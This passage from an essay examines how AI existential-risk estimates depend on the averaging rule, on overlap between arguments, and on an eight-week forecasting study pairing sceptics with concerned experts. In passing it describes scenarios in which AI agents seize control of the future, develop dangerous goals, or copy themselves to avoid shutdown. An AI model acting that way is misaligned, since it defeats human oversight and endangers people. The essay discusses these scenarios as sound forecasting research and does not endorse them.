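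The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results was about 9.7%. Multiplying the arithmetic means for each step also gives about 9.7%, as it should when each answer is drawn independently. With the geometric mean of odds, the result depends on the order of the calculation. Applying it to the 5,000 results gives 1.6%, but when Bates applied it to each step first and then multiplied, he got 18.7%. The geometric mean of odds moves an average towards 0% or 100%, whichever the figures are nearer to. It therefore raises the average of answers above 50%, which were common for the separate steps, and lowers the average of their products, which were mostly small.

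Another commenter objected to mixing different people's answers. Suppose Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each a 99% chance. Aida's overall estimate is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. If one of them understands AI and we don't know which, the risk is about 47%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 0.4%. Using Aida's answers for some steps and Bjorn's for others describes a world that neither believes in. Bates replied that his respondents' answers were only weakly correlated. When he kept each person's answers together, though, the arithmetic mean rose to 17.3% and the geometric mean to 2.3%.

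The 1.6% figure also depended on a few extreme answers. After Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Almost every respondent's own estimate was higher than 1.6%.

Bates answered that critics were paying too much attention to the choice of average. He mainly argued that the spread of possible risks matters, because the best policy in a low-risk world differs from the best policy in a high-risk one. If a house has either sound wiring or wiring that is likely to start a fire, the owner should find out which before choosing insurance. This is good advice, but until she finds out, her chance of a fire is still the arithmetic average.

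His survey also can't show how likely we are to be in a low-risk world. Two people might both say 50%, one because she thinks the outcome is a coin toss and the other because he thinks the problem is either very easy or nearly impossible. Their answers look identical in the survey, though only he thinks we might already be almost safe.

Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its 2023 contest for work that challenged its views on AI, and said the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. The essay was right that people should report how uncertain they are. But its optimistic headline result came from its averaging rule, and an ordinary average of the same answers would have given a risk about six times higher.

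### Many weak arguments for danger

Sinick's method doesn't inherently favor the conclusion that AI is safe, because people can collect weak arguments for danger too. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (August 2024) collects such arguments and gives counterarguments to each. The first argument is that people will build AI agents, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and make them capable enough to take control of the future. Another cites expert opinion.

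Suppose someone starts with a 1% estimate of the risk and gives each of the ten arguments a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the arguments were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and her estimate would rise to 37%. But AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* warns that the arguments often don't use independent evidence or describe independent scenarios. If they amount to three independent arguments, her estimate rises only to 3.3%. Weighing many arguments can therefore produce a high or low estimate, depending mostly on how much they overlap.

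AI Impacts also invited readers to judge each argument in a poll. In the LessWrong discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one commenter explaining the wording took it to mean that readers should give the probability of catastrophe a person would reach after seeing that one argument. He thought asking for a likelihood ratio would be worse, because the arguments' ratios are not conditionally independent. Another reader was worried about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained why very well, and voted that the authors had more arguments to find.

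A third reader, commenting on AI Impacts' blog, complained that the poll didn't distinguish between a possible catastrophe and a likely one. This reader had often answered "no" because an argument didn't make catastrophe likely, though the argument from expert opinion mentions a risk of only 5%. Someone who answers this way could reject all ten arguments one at a time without noticing that together they are evidence of a serious risk. Sinick described the same mistake in his own earlier reasoning, and here it leads to optimism.

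The organisation's small surveys of the American public did not settle how persuasive the arguments are. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes the first results as very confusing, and the organisation eventually ran four rounds.

People can write an equally long list for the other side. An AI researcher did so in *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, which calls the risk "absolutely real" but far enough away that work on both AI's abilities and its safety should continue. This optimism depends on slow progress, so evidence of rapid progress would count directly against it. Such evidence would count much less against someone who expects powerful AI soon and thinks people will be able to control it.

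Cluster thinking also discounts long arguments for safety as much as long arguments for danger. A detailed argument that good training, monitoring and cautious companies leave a risk of only 0.01% could be flawed, and the chance that it is may account for most of the real risk, as with the argument about the particle accelerator.

Giving some weight to people who disagree has a similar effect on very low estimates. In their reviews of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad estimated the risk at 0.00002% and Kokotajlo at 65%. If Thorstad used an arithmetic mean and gave Kokotajlo's estimate 1% of the weight, his own would rise to 0.65%, more than 30,000 times as high. If Kokotajlo did the same with Thorstad's estimate, his own would fall only to about 64%. If Thorstad used the geometric mean of odds instead, his estimate would barely change. Whether cluster thinkers are biased toward optimism therefore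 depends partly on how they average.

### Eight weeks of discussion between sceptics and worriers

If the two sides differed mainly because they had considered different arguments, a long discussion should bring their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a study that people who disagree carry out together. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts in the field) and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. It found the concerned experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism community.

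Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. These are the median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

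Many participants said that even these small changes did not come from the discussion. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

The institute also asked them to find *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments mostly hadn't moved the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would affect them. The concerned group would be less worried if several more years passed without one. People often argue about economic growth from AI and progress on many of its abilities, but these were poor cruxes.

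The institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. This is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could close much more. General outlook doesn't necessarily explain the other 95%. The institute didn't estimate a share for outlook, and several questions together might explain more than one does, though the institute didn't know how strongly their answers were correlated.

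Some of the gap came from disagreements about the more distant future, including how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Both groups expected AI to outdo people at most kinds of thinking this century, so the sceptics were optimistic partly because they expected this replacement to take centuries.

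The gap was much smaller over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. This question also covered more kinds of harm, so the longer period doesn't account for the whole change. Even so, people who put the risk of disaster at 30% are hardly confident that AI will be safe, and many of the sceptics thought their own estimates for this century were worryingly high.

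The study also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. This is the most direct evidence that trust in long arguments goes with higher estimates of AI risk. It doesn't show that one causes the other, because the institute chose 22 people who already disagreed. The groups also differed in other ways, such as how many superforecasters they included.

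A commenter on the study suggested that the style of argument might follow from the conclusion. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to history, while someone who expects a break with history has to explain how it would happen, which takes several steps. Another commenter asked whether the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects. If they trusted such arguments only about AI, they might just be defending an idea they liked.

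The sceptics' doubts about long arguments have a similar weakness. The concerned group began the summary of its own position by claiming that survival requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely, but the sceptics left this out of their summary of the group's case. If survival depends on several conditions, distrusting long arguments should make people less confident of survival too.

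Most of the questions will be settled in 2030, and the institute hopes the answers will show which group forecasts AI better over several years. It also wants to test whether people who trust theoretical arguments are more or less accurate in general. If the sceptics repeatedly missed dangers that others had predicted from multi-step arguments, that would be much better evidence of an optimistic bias than their low estimates are.
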